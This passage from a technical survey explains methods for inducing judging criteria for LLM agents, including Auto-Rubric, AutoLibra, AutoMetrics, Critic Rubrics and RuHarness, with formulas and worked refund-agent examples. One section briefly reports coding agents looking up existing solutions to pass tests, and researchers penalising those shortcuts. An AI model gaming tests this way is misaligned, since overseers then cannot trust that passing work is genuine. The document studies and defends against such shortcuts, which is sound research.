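The algorithm first shows a model each pair of responses with the preferred one marked, and prompts it for principles that explain the choice. It then groups similar principles by their embeddings and keeps one at random from each group. Next, a model applies each remaining principle to every pair and labels it as favouring the first response, favouring the second or irrelevant. The algorithm discards principles that don't help to reproduce the original choices, ranks the rest by right answers minus wrong ones, and keeps the top n.

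Unlike SPUR, this method tests every surviving principle against the labels. By default, it also drops any principle relevant to less than 10% of the pairs, to avoid overly specific rules. Suppose "prefer the agent that asks which order the customer means" is right on 12 of 200 pairs, wrong on 3 and irrelevant to the rest. The principle would be useful, but the method would drop it because it is relevant to only 7.5% of the pairs. Unless the company lowered the limit, the method would often drop rules against rare but serious actions too.

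Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on invented preferences, such as cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream. From 30 pairs, it produced principles that helped a model reproduce the choices. They then used human judgments from the AlpacaEval dataset, with 65 pairs for learning and 65 for testing. GPT-4o did about as well with the induced principles as with an ordinary judging prompt, presumably because its default choices already matched most of the annotators' preferences. When the researchers reversed every label, GPT-4o matched 27% of the labels with the ordinary prompt and 66% with the induced principles. The principles therefore help most when the labels conflict with the judge's default choices, as they might for a company with unusual policies. The judge must also be able to follow the principles, since GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels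 when given the same list.

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method in which a model proposes criteria to explain why one response in a pair was preferred. A judge then uses the criteria to choose between the two responses. If the judge picks the wrong one, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. Most of the improvement comes within the first few attempts.

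The method next compresses the accumulated criteria into a smaller set with little repetition. It measures variety with a quantity called the coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m)).

Here E holds the embeddings of the m criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. The value is higher when the embeddings point in different directions. For one criterion with an embedding of length 1, it is about 0.80. Adding a duplicate leaves it at 0.80, while adding a completely unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. Adding a third criterion that duplicates one of those two lowers it to 1.07. At each step, the algorithm adds the criterion that raises the value most, and it stops when new batches of pairs contribute almost nothing. On one dataset, it stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which a model then organised under five headings.

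Both steps carry a risk. With ten attempts, a model can find a justification for almost any choice, including a mistaken one. By the end, the criteria reproduced 95.8% of the human choices in one dataset, though some of those choices were surely careless, and 99.2% of GPT-4's choices in another. The coding rate does not depend on the labels, so a criterion that fits its own pair but misleads the judge on others can be kept because it is unusual.

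Even so, the full procedure worked better than simpler versions. Xie and colleagues tested it on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, two collections of responses already known to be better or worse. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, choosing criteria by coding rate instead of at random raised accuracy from 79.1% to 82.3% on the first benchmark and from 86.8% to 88.1% on the second. Checking each revision against the label added only 0.3 points on the first but 2.3 on the second, compared with revising without this check. Five complete runs on different samples of pairs gave nearly the same accuracy.

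Auto-Rubric and Inverse Constitutional AI perform more similarly than the Auto-Rubric paper's description suggests. The paper says the older method often lacks verification, although that method does test each principle on the whole dataset. Averaged over four benchmarks, Auto-Rubric scored 2.7 points higher with Qwen3-32B as the judge, 1.1 higher with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.15 higher with Qwen3-8B, but 1.0 lower with Qwen3-14B. With all four judges, both lists of criteria did better than judging without criteria.

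None of these pairs came from agent logs. Comparing two agents in the same way would require running the same request twice, which rarely happens in a live service because a customer who wants a refund, for example, asks for it once.

### Later tests of SPUR

Other researchers have used SPUR mainly as a baseline, and it has usually done poorly. Biyani and colleagues ran it on their debugging conversations, where it reached 58% accuracy on a test set that was half good and half bad. SPUR's published Bing list, learned from a different service, reached 70%. Lin and colleagues had found the reverse, which suggests that 50 training conversations with few signs of the user's mood were not enough. The rating scale explains part of the low score, since the same SPUR criteria also reached 70% when the judge used the five-point agreement scale. RUBICON reached 76%, no higher than a Bing list that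 an engineer had adapted by hand.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, used the same three public datasets as the original study but classified each user message and added a third label, "neutral", for SPUR scores close to zero. SPUR's F1, now averaged equally over the three labels, was 36 on MWOZ, 32 on SGD and 42 on ReDial, lower than GPT-4's F1 with three examples. SPUR's accuracy on SGD was 48.4%, but always answering "satisfied" would have done nearly as well, since about 47.6% of all labels were "satisfied".

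The researchers' own method, PRAISE, scored between 57 and 64. It also has a model propose criteria, but keeps a criterion only if it improves predictions on held-out labels. This check is sensible, though PRAISE learned from 80% of each dataset, far more than the small samples SPUR was designed for. Kim and colleagues attribute SPUR's weak result to its focus on whole conversations. A list that summarises an entire exchange may well be unsuited to judging one message, so the result is weak evidence about how well SPUR works in its original use.

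In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (May 2026) tested a SPUR-style judge on 6,474 assistant turns from conversations about planning recipes, gifts, trips or courses of study, which 90 Chinese users had rated from 1 to 5. Among the judges given no information about the individual user, the SPUR-style one was best at finding dissatisfied turns, with an F1 of 0.30 out of 1, against 0.26 for a judge with a fixed task rubric and 0.17 for one with no examples or rubric. That score is still low, since labelling every turn dissatisfied would score about 0.27 if, as in the full collection, about 16% of turns were rated 3 or lower.

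The SPUR-style judge agreed less with the users' exact ratings than any other judge in this group, but the test put it at a disadvantage. It gave one overall verdict of satisfied or dissatisfied, which the researchers converted to a 4 or a 3, so it could not predict a 1, 2 or 5. It also ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model, and Lin and colleagues had warned that smaller models struggled to score the individual criteria.

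The best judge in the benchmark also learned from labelled conversations, but separately for each user. A model compared the turns that a user had rated 3, 4 and 5 and wrote down what seemed to explain the difference. With its scores adjusted to each user's usual range, this judge reached an F1 of 0.37 on dissatisfied turns. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the users' own, compared with 0.11 for the SPUR-style judge. A shared list may therefore fall short partly because users disagree about what a good answer is.

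## Inducing criteria from reviewers' written comments

A reviewer could write of conversation A, "It refunded the lamp without asking which order the customer meant." This comment would give a model the specific mistake, which a thumbs down would not. AutoLibra, which Zhu and colleagues developed at Stanford and two other universities, turns such comments into criteria. It follows the outline of thematic analysis, in which social scientists label passages of text and then group the labels into themes.

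### From a comment to a metric

The researchers collected one comment per log. In CoGym, where people work with an agent on jobs such as planning a trip, 197 comments came from the users themselves. Five of the researchers read and commented on 100 logs from each of the other three environments: Sotopia, where agents act out social situations, and WebArena and WebVoyager, where agents carry out tasks on websites. These five had instructions to name specific good or bad behaviour and avoid remarks like "The agent is good at solving the task".

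In the first step, GPT-4o reads the log and the comment, splits the comment into separate points and finds the part of the log that each point refers to. It records each point as

(behaviour, feedback, sign).

One CoGym user liked the agent's itinerary but complained that the agent froze in the last few minutes. This comment contains two points. The first consists of a behaviour (drafting a 20-day itinerary for the Maldives), feedback (the itinerary is consistent) and a plus sign. The second, about the freezing, gets a minus sign.

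Next, the model o3-mini groups the points from all the logs by behaviour. Praise and complaints can go in the same group. The complaint about freezing belongs with another user's praise for an agent that quickly wrote and ran a Python script, because both concern how promptly the agent responds. SPUR, by contrast, keeps satisfaction and dissatisfaction apart throughout. Each group becomes a "metric", AutoLibra's name for a criterion with a definition, a list of good behaviours and a list of bad ones. For example, one metric for a puzzle game concerns immovable obstacles, and it counts planning a way around a wall as good and repeatedly trying to push it as bad.

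Zhu and colleagues prompt o3-mini to group only very similar behaviours, but not to tie a metric to one website or character. They had first tried K-means, a standard clustering method, on embeddings of the points, but it grouped them mostly by task. In a refund service, that might put every point about kettles together, whether the agent had misread an order or been rude.

A judge, again o3-mini, then reads each log and gives every metric a verdict of +1, −1 or not applicable. An agent's score on a metric is

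score = number of +1 verdicts / (number of +1 verdicts + number of −1 verdicts).

An agent whose calls never fail therefore gains nothing from a metric about failed calls, whereas RUBICON would give it half marks. However, a score of 67% could come from three logs or from 80, so readers also need the number of logs. A single verdict per log also hides mixed behaviour, such as when an agent asks which order the customer means for one refund but guesses for the next.

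### Coverage and redundancy

In the last step, GPT-4o compares the judge's verdicts with the reviewer's points. It looks for the best match for each point, pairing plus points only with +1 verdicts and minus points only with −1 verdicts, and it can decide that a point has no match. Two measures then pool the results from all the logs:

coverage = points with a matching verdict / all points

redundancy = verdicts with no matching point / all verdicts

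Only +1 and −1 count as verdicts here. Suppose a reviewer writes about conversation A, "It refunded the lamp without asking which order the customer meant, but it did state the amount." The judge applies five metrics.

| Metric | Verdict | Matching point |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the order | −1 | It didn't ask which order |
| Reporting the result | +1 | It stated the amount |
| Verifying the customer's identity | −1 | None |
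| Courtesy | +1 | None |
| Handling failed calls | Not applicable | None |

Both points have a match, so coverage is 100%. Two of the four verdicts match no point, so redundancy is 50%. Suppose the reviewer of a second conversation raises three points and the judge gives four verdicts, only one of which matches a point. For the two conversations together, coverage is 3/5, or 60%, and redundancy is 5/8, or 62.5%.

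The name "redundancy" is misleading. In conversation A, the agent skipped the identity check, and the reviewer didn't mention it. The verdict that reports the skipped check is correct, and perhaps more serious than anything in the comment, but it raises redundancy as much as a false verdict or a duplicate metric would.

Short comments also make high redundancy unavoidable, because each point matches at most one verdict. If reviewers raise 1.5 points per log on average and the judge gives six verdicts, redundancy cannot fall below 75%, even when every verdict is correct and no two metrics overlap. In an illustration from WebVoyager, Zhu and colleagues report overall redundancy of 75% and coverage of 82%. Those figures could come from a list with too many metrics or from a good list applied to brief comments.

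Coverage only measures the points the reviewer raised, so a judge could be wrong about everything else and still reach 100%. When coverage is low, the cause may be the list of metrics or the judge. In one WebVoyager log, the reviewer praised the agent for finding a recipe efficiently. The list had a suitable metric, but the judge marked it not applicable, so the point went uncovered.

### Choosing how many metrics to keep

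AutoLibra generates 20 candidate sets, each with 4 to 13 metrics. It keeps the sets whose coverage is within one percentage point of the highest and picks the one with the lowest redundancy. It then generates new sets within two metrics of the chosen set's size and repeats the process until coverage and redundancy settle, usually within three rounds.

Suppose a set of 12 metrics has 85% coverage and 74% redundancy, a set of eight has 84.5% and 66%, and a set of five has 80% and 55%. The set of five has too little coverage to qualify, and the set of eight is better than the set of 12 because it has less redundancy.

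Putting coverage first is sensible because redundancy penalises true findings, but the tie-break can still do harm. If reviewers rarely mention identity checks, a metric about them adds almost nothing to coverage and produces an unmatched verdict in nearly every log. The procedure will then tend to select a set without that metric, even if identity checks matter a great deal to the company.

Coverage levelled off at six to ten metrics, depending on the environment. Zhu and colleagues also tried more elaborate searches, including genetic algorithms, but none gave better results.

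### How much of the feedback the metrics covered

The best coverage, meaning the share of points with a matching verdict, was 88% on both WebArena and WebVoyager. It was only 60% on Sotopia, even though the metrics came from the same environment and much the same kind of comment. The researchers suggest that Sotopia's tasks are too varied for a short list of metrics.

Coverage fell by less than 5% on logs held out from the induction. This is encouraging, but the test was small. With 20 held-out logs (a fifth of 100) and one or two points per comment, a single point is worth 2.5 to 5 percentage points of coverage. The same small group of researchers also wrote the held-out comments for Sotopia and the web tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the metrics would cover a new reviewer's concerns.

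Removing the examples of good and bad behaviour lowered coverage by as much as 30% on CoGym, so a company that copied only the definitions into its checklist could lose much of the benefit.

### How far people checked the steps

People checked three of the four steps by marking whether the model's output was completely correct. They checked 40 cases per step in each of five environments.

| Step | Average share correct | Lowest share in one environment |
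|---|---|---|
| Splitting comments and finding the behaviour | 0.95 | 0.93 (WebVoyager and the puzzle game Baba-Is-AI) |
| Judging logs | 0.92 | 0.85 (Sotopia) |
| Matching verdicts with points | 0.90 | 0.83 (WebVoyager) |

The averages are accurate to within about 0.04, but the figures for individual environments are much less precise. The 0.83, for example, is based on 40 cases, so the true value could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 0.9. The checkers also saw the model's answer before giving their opinion, which probably made them more likely to agree with it. If errors in the three steps were independent, all three would be right about 79% of the time.

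WebVoyager tied for the highest coverage and had the least reliable matching. A model that accepts loose matches would inflate coverage, and the published figures don't show whether the errors were mostly loose matches or missed matches. It would be worth having people redo the matching on a sample before relying on a coverage figure.

Nobody checked the grouping directly, because sorting more than 400 points by hand would have taken too long. Zhu and colleagues instead treat high coverage as indirect evidence that the grouping worked. High coverage does suggest that the groups are usable, but it doesn't show that a person would have grouped the points the same way, because a metric that combined two quite different faults could also match many comments.

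Another limit is that the reviewers, apart from the CoGym users, were experts in AI agents who knew what the method needed. Zhu and colleagues did not study how a reviewer's experience affects the metrics. Ordinary customer-service reviewers may well write vaguer comments, which would be harder to tie to a behaviour.

When a reviewer writes a single comment on a whole log, GPT-4o also has to infer which moment the comment refers to. Comments attached to particular passages would avoid this. *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a method that infers a rubric from such inline comments, uses it to predict what reviewers will write, and revises the rubric where the predictions fail. For research proposals, essays and medical chats, its predictions matched reviewers' comments better than the predictions of a model without a rubric. Where a reference rubric existed, the revisions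 also made the inferred rubric more similar to it. The experiments did not include agent logs.

### Adding metrics as the agent changes

An agent that gets better at a task starts to fail in new ways, so an old list of metrics can go out of date. AutoLibra can extend the list by giving the grouping model the existing metrics along with new comments. The model must not change the existing definitions, but it can add examples to them and create new metrics.

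Zhu and colleagues tried this on Baba-Is-AI, a game in which the player wins by pushing word blocks to change the rules. Before each revision of the agent's prompt, they commented on 18 logs from six of the game's 40 tasks. Over four rounds, the list grew from four metrics to nine and coverage rose from 65% to 92%. Redundancy began at 58% and ended at 59%. Some of the nine metrics look alike, such as "Rule Modification" and "Rule Manipulation and Execution". The judge at least treated these two differently, giving the final agent 62% on the first and about 36% on the second.

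Two of the researchers rewrote the agent's prompt to raise its scores on the metrics, without considering its success rate. The success rate rose from 30% to 55% over all 40 tasks, and from 33% to 53% on the 34 tasks that no comments came from. However, nobody tried rewriting the prompt after reading the same logs without any metrics, which might have helped about as much.

Zhu and colleagues made a better comparison in an experiment on web agents. They trained an agent on the 10% of its runs that scored highest on the induced metrics, and over three rounds its success rate on WebVoyager rose from 34.8% to 39.7%. When a judge selected the runs by checking only whether the agent had reached its goal, the success rate did not improve significantly.

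### AutoMetrics: criteria and weights from a few dozen ratings

AutoLibra does not weight its metrics, and it needs written comments. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a developer has only a small number of ratings, thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes, or accept-or-reject decisions. A model reads a description of the task and examples of good and bad outputs, then proposes what might explain the difference. By default, it produces ten single criteria and five rubrics that describe each score from 1 to 5. The method also builds two general judges, one with rated examples in its prompt and one with an automatically improved prompt.

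To these candidates, AutoMetrics can add existing measures from a collection of 48, such as formulas for readability. It narrows the pool to 30 and scores the rated outputs on each one. It then sets the weights with partial least squares, a form of regression that copes with many overlapping predictors and few ratings. Let X hold the scores, with a row for each output and a column for each candidate, and let y hold the human ratings. After putting all the columns on the same scale, the method finds the weights w, with a total length of 1, that maximise

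cov(Xw, y)².

The solution weights each candidate criterion in proportion to its correlation with the ratings. If "the agent confirms the order" has a correlation of 0.6 and "the agent is brief" has 0.3, the first counts twice as much. This is more stable than ordinary regression when there is little data, but near-duplicate criteria each get full weight, so one fault can count twice.

The method keeps the five candidates with the largest weights, refits the weights, and drops any model-written criterion whose weight is negative. The rationale is that these criteria are all meant to describe something good, so a negative weight is probably an accident of the data. But a negative weight might sometimes reflect a real finding, such as that customers dislike long apologies, and this rule would discard it.

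Performance levelled off at about 80 ratings in tests on sentence simplification, chatbot answers and code completion. Ryan and colleagues then compared AutoMetrics with a plain judge that received only the human raters' instructions. The figures are Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of items and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Dataset | Plain judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | Plain judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini |
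|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence simplification | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.272 | 0.321 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.259 | 0.324 |
| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.161 | 0.334 |
| Code completion | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.069 | 0.160 |
| Travel plans (CoGym) | 0.276 | 0.365 | 0.199 | −0.034 |

The abstract gives the largest gain as 33.4%, but the rise from 0.272 to 0.382 on product descriptions is about 40%. Much of that gain may be due to a weak baseline. The plain judge's entire prompt for product descriptions was "Is this response good (1) or bad (0)?", and its prompt for code completion was just as short. AutoMetrics with Qwen3-32B added only 0.022 on simplification and 0.008 on chatbot answers, where the human raters had detailed guidelines. So the induced criteria seem most useful for tasks that have no written guidelines.

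CoGym is the only agent dataset in the table, and its results are the least certain. It contains 72 rated travel plans, 37 of them for training, well below the recommended 80. With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics did no better than a method that writes three criteria from the user's request alone (0.365 against 0.353, with wide margins of error). With GPT-4o-mini, its scores had essentially no relation to the users' ratings, although Ryan and colleagues describe AutoMetrics as the best option whichever model runs it. The existing measures may have added noise. In a tuning experiment with Qwen3-32B, the model-written criteria reached 0.433 alone and 0.329 when existing measures were added. AutoMetrics now leaves those measures out by default when it has fewer than 80 ratings.

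A second agent test used the airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran an agent eight times on each of 25 tasks and labelled the 200 runs with the benchmark's pass or fail results instead of human ratings. AutoMetrics selected five criteria, then dropped two because their weights were negative. The remaining three were about applying membership benefits correctly, handing the customer to a human when necessary, and following airline policy.

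An automatic optimiser then rewrote the agent's prompt to score well on these three criteria. On 25 other tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the optimiser used the real test results. That difference is one task in 25, so the criteria did about as well as the tests. The criteria themselves came from test results, so the experiment doesn't show whether 200 human ratings would have worked equally well. Ryan and colleagues warn that runs of only 25 tasks can produce criteria that reflect quirks of those tasks, and they recommend that an expert review the list. They also found that criteria developed with one judge model work less well with another, so a company that upgrades its judge should run the induction again.

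## Inducing criteria from agent runs that succeeded or failed

Most agent runs get no rating or comment, but afterwards a test usually passes or fails, a project accepts the agent's code or leaves it out, or the user sends another message. Two methods from 2026 turn these events into criteria. Wang and colleagues built Critic Rubrics from real use of the coding agent OpenHands. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, which uses benchmark runs and keeps rewriting its list of criteria as the agent improves.

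### Tests, merges and replies often disagree

A test result and a project's decision to accept a change are different signals. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. This adjustment was large because they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had merged. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had no chance to revise their work.

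Tests can also reward the wrong behaviour. In one set of coding runs from *The Verification Horizon*, agents retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of runs. Those runs passed the tests 72% of the time, about 12 points above the average. A method that looks for behaviours common in passing runs and rare in failing ones could therefore recommend looking up the answer. The researchers instead kept a list of forbidden shortcuts and had a reviewing agent search new runs for others. When they penalised these shortcuts in training, the share of runs that passed without using a shortcut rose from 40% to 61%.

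The user's next message is more informative but mostly neutral. The same researchers had a model label 535,737 exchanges between a company's software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the users' replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Satisfied users tend to go straight to their next request. A method that starts from these labels will have nearly six negative replies for every positive one, so it will probably produce mostly negative criteria.

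The proportions also depend on the users and the labelling method. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, who pushed back in 45.7% of turns, more than twice the rate among the company's engineers. Part of the difference may come from the company's labelling prompt, which defaults to "neutral" in doubtful cases.

### Code survival

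A programmer's conversation with an agent can cover several requests, so Wang and colleagues split each conversation into segments that begin with a user's message and end when the agent signals that it has finished. Conversation A would be a single segment, and a reply from the customer would start the next one.

The success labels come from pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers propose to a project. When a project merges a pull request, every segment that contributed to it gets a positive label, even if later work replaced its code. Code survival is more precise:

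survival = lines still present in the final merged change / all lines the segment added or modified.

If the agent writes 80 lines in a segment and 60 of them reach the final version, survival is 0.75. If someone undoes all the work, survival is 0. Wang and colleagues left a segment unlabelled when they couldn't tell with confidence which code came from it. Of 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations, 5,349 (4%) had a survival label and 9,750 (6%) had a merge label.

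Agent-written code can survive because it is good or because nobody looked at it closely. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of it reached users' commits (saved batches of changes). The figure was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code and 55.9% where people and agents wrote it together, but they warn that the higher figure may reflect less scrutiny. Code from the agent-written sessions also introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per committed line as code that people wrote.

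A refund service could use a similar signal, such as whether a refund goes 30 days without a reversal or dispute. It would have the same weakness, since a run would count as a success if the customer never checked their bank statement.

### How experts and models arrived at 24 features

Wang and colleagues sampled real conversations and benchmark runs, then used two models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, to suggest behaviours that separated the successful ones from the rest. Experts merged suggestions that overlapped, split those that were too broad and tightened the definitions. They repeated this until the list stopped changing, at 24 features: 13 faults in the agent's behaviour, 9 features of the user's follow-up message and 2 kinds of technical failure. The paper doesn't report how many experts took part or how often they disagreed.

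o3 then labelled all the segments using the log and the user's next message, if there was one, but without information on whether the code had survived or the project had merged it. With that information, it could easily have found a fault to explain why code was discarded. The blinding is only partial, however, because a reply such as "undo all of that" reveals a good deal about the outcome.

o3 took about 17 seconds per segment and was too slow and expensive for live use. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller critic model, based on Qwen3-4B, which takes about one second to predict both the 24 features and the chance of success. The feature labels let it learn from the 96% of segments that have no survival label.

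### What the critic could predict

The main measure is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen successful segment higher than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows AUC on held-out segments from real use.

| What the critic learned from | Predicting merges | Predicting code survival |
|---|---|---|
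| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real use, outcome labels only | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real use, outcome labels and 24 features | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Critics trained only on benchmark runs performed near chance. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) suggests this is because goals change during real sessions, and success often depends on whether the work gets through review. METR's finding that some changes pass the tests but wouldn't be merged is consistent with this explanation. Criteria induced from benchmark failures may therefore not pick out the conversations that a company's own customers dislike.

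The contribution of the 24 features is less clear. They lowered AUC for merges. For survival, they helped only when a segment counted as a success if every line had survived. AUC was 0.54 when half the lines had to survive, and 0.51 when the critic predicted the exact share of surviving lines. OpenHands presents the gap between 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merges as evidence that survival is the better training signal. But without the features the two AUCs are almost equal, and each critic was tested only on the kind of label it was trained on.

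The features made more difference when the critic had to choose between several attempts at the same task. Wang and colleagues tested this on 148 benchmark tasks where some of eight runs had succeeded and others had failed. Random choice picked a successful run 57.9% of the time. The critic trained on survival labels alone did so 63.6% of the time, and 73.8% with the features added. The critic trained on benchmark runs was worse than random, at 45.6%. On the benchmark's other 352 tasks, the runs all succeeded or all failed, so the choice makes no difference. Over all 500 tasks, the best critic's gain over random choice is therefore just under five points.

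Half of those runs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and half from Claude Opus 4.5. The critic without the features did 8.1 points worse than chance when choosing among four Opus runs, but 7.0 points better than chance on Sonnet. The critic with the features beat chance on both, by 2.6 and 3.9 points. Learning to recognise faults such as skipped tests probably made the critic less dependent on patterns specific to one model.

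Wang and colleagues also had the critic accept the first attempt that scored above 0.5. They report a gain of 17.7 points over random choice, with an average of 1.35 attempts. This is hard to reconcile with their gain of only 8.9 points from choosing the better of two attempts. The two gains may have been measured against different baselines.

They also used the critic to select training examples for another coding model, which solved 46.6% of benchmark tasks before training. Training on the critic's choices raised this to 47.8%, a difference of six tasks in 500. Training on examples whose code had fully survived raised it to 50.4%. Where real outcomes are available, they seem to be a better guide for selecting examples than the critic's predictions.

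OpenHands nevertheless uses the critic in its product. According to *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026), the critic scores the agent's work during the run, and a low score can stop the run or trigger another attempt before a human reviews any code.

### RuHarness: from a failed run to a criterion

A harness is the software around a model: its instructions, tools, memory and rules for when to stop. RuHarness improves the harness over several rounds, using its criteria to identify what to fix next, and leaves the model unchanged.

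In each round, the agent first attempts a set of tasks. For every failed run, a model writes a report identifying the step where progress stopped, quoting what the agent did there and naming a specific action it could have taken instead. The prompt rules out advice like "should have been more careful". If the customer in conversation A had meant the kettle, the model would point to the refund call at line 4 and suggest asking which order the customer meant.

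The model then compares the failure reports with reports on successful runs and proposes new criteria, worded as things the agent should do. Its input also includes the current list of criteria, the failures that none of them explains, and the criteria that nearly every run violates. A judge uses the logs to label each old and new criterion "satisfied", "violated" or "not applicable", and is not given the run's outcome. For each violation, it must give the step and an exact quotation.

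A new criterion must then pass an admission test. RuHarness rejects it in any of three cases:

- more than 80% of the verdicts are "not applicable";
- no failed run violates it;
- over 90% of runs violate it, and so do over 90% of the successful ones.

These thresholds are low, and a new criterion is tested on the same runs it was drawn from, so one that fits those runs by chance could easily pass.

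### The utility formula

After admission, RuHarness gives each criterion a utility score, using the judge's verdicts and the test results:

U = D + 0.5C + P + 0.5N − 0.5Red.

One example uses 40 runs of the refund agent and the criterion "before issuing a refund, the agent establishes which order the customer means".

| | Violated | Satisfied | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 failed runs | 12 | 4 | 4 |
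| 20 successful runs | 3 | 12 | 5 |

Suppose also that four of the failed runs violate no other criterion. The most similar criterion on the list has 11 violations, and six of them are in runs that also violate this one.

| Term | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| D, discrimination | Violation rate in failed runs minus the rate in successful runs, leaving out "not applicable" | 12/16 − 3/15 = 0.55 |
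| C, coverage | Share of all failed runs that violate the criterion | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| P, predictive validity | Failure rate among runs that violate the criterion, minus the failure rate among all runs to which it applies | 12/15 − 16/31 = 0.28 |
| N, novelty | Share of failed runs that violate this criterion and no other | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| Red, redundancy | Runs that violate both this criterion and its closest neighbour, as a share of runs that violate either | 6/20 = 0.30 |

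The utility is 0.55 + 0.30 + 0.28 + 0.10 − 0.15 = 1.08. Coverage here counts failed runs, while AutoLibra's measure of the same name counts points that reviewers raised.

A high score can be luck if the criterion applied to only a few runs. RuHarness therefore ranks criteria by a conservative estimate of their utility. It adds 0.5 to each of the six counts in the first table, then draws 2,000 sets of proportions plausible given those counts. It recalculates D, C and P for each draw and takes the utility that 80% of the draws exceed. If two criteria have the same utility, the one with more evidence normally ranks higher. The top ten criteria guide the next changes to the harness.

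The model can propose up to three versions of the harness per round. RuHarness adopts the best one only if it raises the success rate on separate validation tasks by more than five points. The criteria thus influence which changes the model proposes, but RuHarness uses task results to decide whether to keep them.

### Probation, active, dormant, retired

Only active criteria take part in the ranking. The rules for moving between the four states are mechanical.

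| State | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Probation | Becomes active when P is above 0; retires after four rounds without a violation |
| Active | Becomes dormant after three rounds with violations in under 5% of runs, or with a sustained rise in "not applicable" verdicts; retires after three rounds with P below 0.10 |
| Dormant | Becomes active again when violations reach 15% of runs; retires after four dormant rounds |
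| Retired | Never returns |

The threshold of 0.10 for P could retire a useful criterion simply because the agent fails most of the time. GLM-4.7-Flash, for example, began with a success rate of 13% on information retrieval. If a criterion applied to every run there, its P could not exceed 0.13, even if every violation ended in failure.

Criteria for rare faults may also be lost, even when the faults cause serious harm. A criterion against a safety violation as uncommon as most of those in Claw-Eval would soon become dormant and then be retired.

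### Results on unseen tasks

Chen and colleagues tested RuHarness on information retrieval, office work, software engineering, code writing and mathematics, with 36 to 100 unseen tasks in each field. The table shows success rates averaged over the five fields.

| Model | Original agent | Best rival method | RuHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 44.2% | 49.2% (Agentic Harness Engineering) | 53.7% |
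| GLM-4.7-Flash | 24.5% | 32.7% (Self-Harness) | 38.0% |

RuHarness had the best score, or tied for it, in all ten combinations of model and field, which is more persuasive than its lead in any one of them. Chen and colleagues repeated two of these comparisons three times, and RuHarness led the best rival by an average of 2.7 points in one and 6.5 in the other, or roughly one task in 50 and two in 36.

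They also removed parts of the method with the Qwen model. Without any criteria, the average on unseen tasks fell from 53.7% to 45.8%. When the first round's criteria were kept unchanged throughout the experiment, it fell to 44.4%, practically the same as the original agent's score. Using every criterion instead of the top ten gave 49.0%.

With the frozen list, success on office work dropped from 52% to 34%, while success on information retrieval hardly changed. The frozen criteria were a model's first attempt, based on one round of failures. An expert's list that covered the whole job might have done much better, but the experiment did not include one.

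### Who decides what stays, and what happens as the agent improves

With Critic Rubrics, experts decide which features belong on the list. They can keep a feature that rarely occurs or doesn't predict success, and reject one that merely happens to correlate with good results. RuHarness selects criteria by thresholds instead, which saves labour and lets the list adapt quickly. But nobody checks whether a criterion makes sense, so a shortcut for passing the tests could end up on the list. The experiments show that the criteria helped to improve agents, but not whether a person reading the same logs would agree with the verdicts.

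*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also automates the choice, for agents that answer questions by searching. It samples several runs of the same question and compares the best run with the worst and with the runner-up. It keeps a draft criterion only if its scores vary between runs and rise with the correctness of the answers. A model merges recurring drafts into general criteria, which are dropped if they stop meeting those conditions. Agents trained with these criteria were up to 4.2 points more accurate on average than those trained with the best standard method. Like the methods that use preference pairs, *ARBOR* needs several answers to the same request.

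RuHarness's criteria shift to subtler faults as the agent improves, whereas the Critic Rubrics list stays the same until experts revise it. In the office tasks, an early RuHarness criterion was whether the agent ran the scripts it had written. A later one was whether it read the error messages, and one after that was whether the output file existed under the right name. Violations of newly prioritised criteria fell over the following rounds, mainly where RuHarness had adopted a change to the harness.

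A changing list is useful for finding the next thing to fix but awkward for measuring progress. An agent could improve and still score 70% on one month's criteria and 60% on the next month's, harder ones. *RISED* (Wang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed list so that the researchers could compare runs across different tasks and stages of training. Models compiled its 82 good and bad behaviours before the main training began. A company that used RuHarness could get some of the same benefit by continuing to apply its retired criteria to new logs, which would also show whether an old fault had come back.

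## Wording and scoring positive and negative criteria

The refund agent should establish which order a customer means before it issues a refund. A checklist writer can word this rule as a criterion in four ways, depending on whether the criterion describes good or bad behaviour and whether it contains "not".

| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive criterion | The agent establishes the order before it issues a refund | The agent does not issue a refund before it has established the order |
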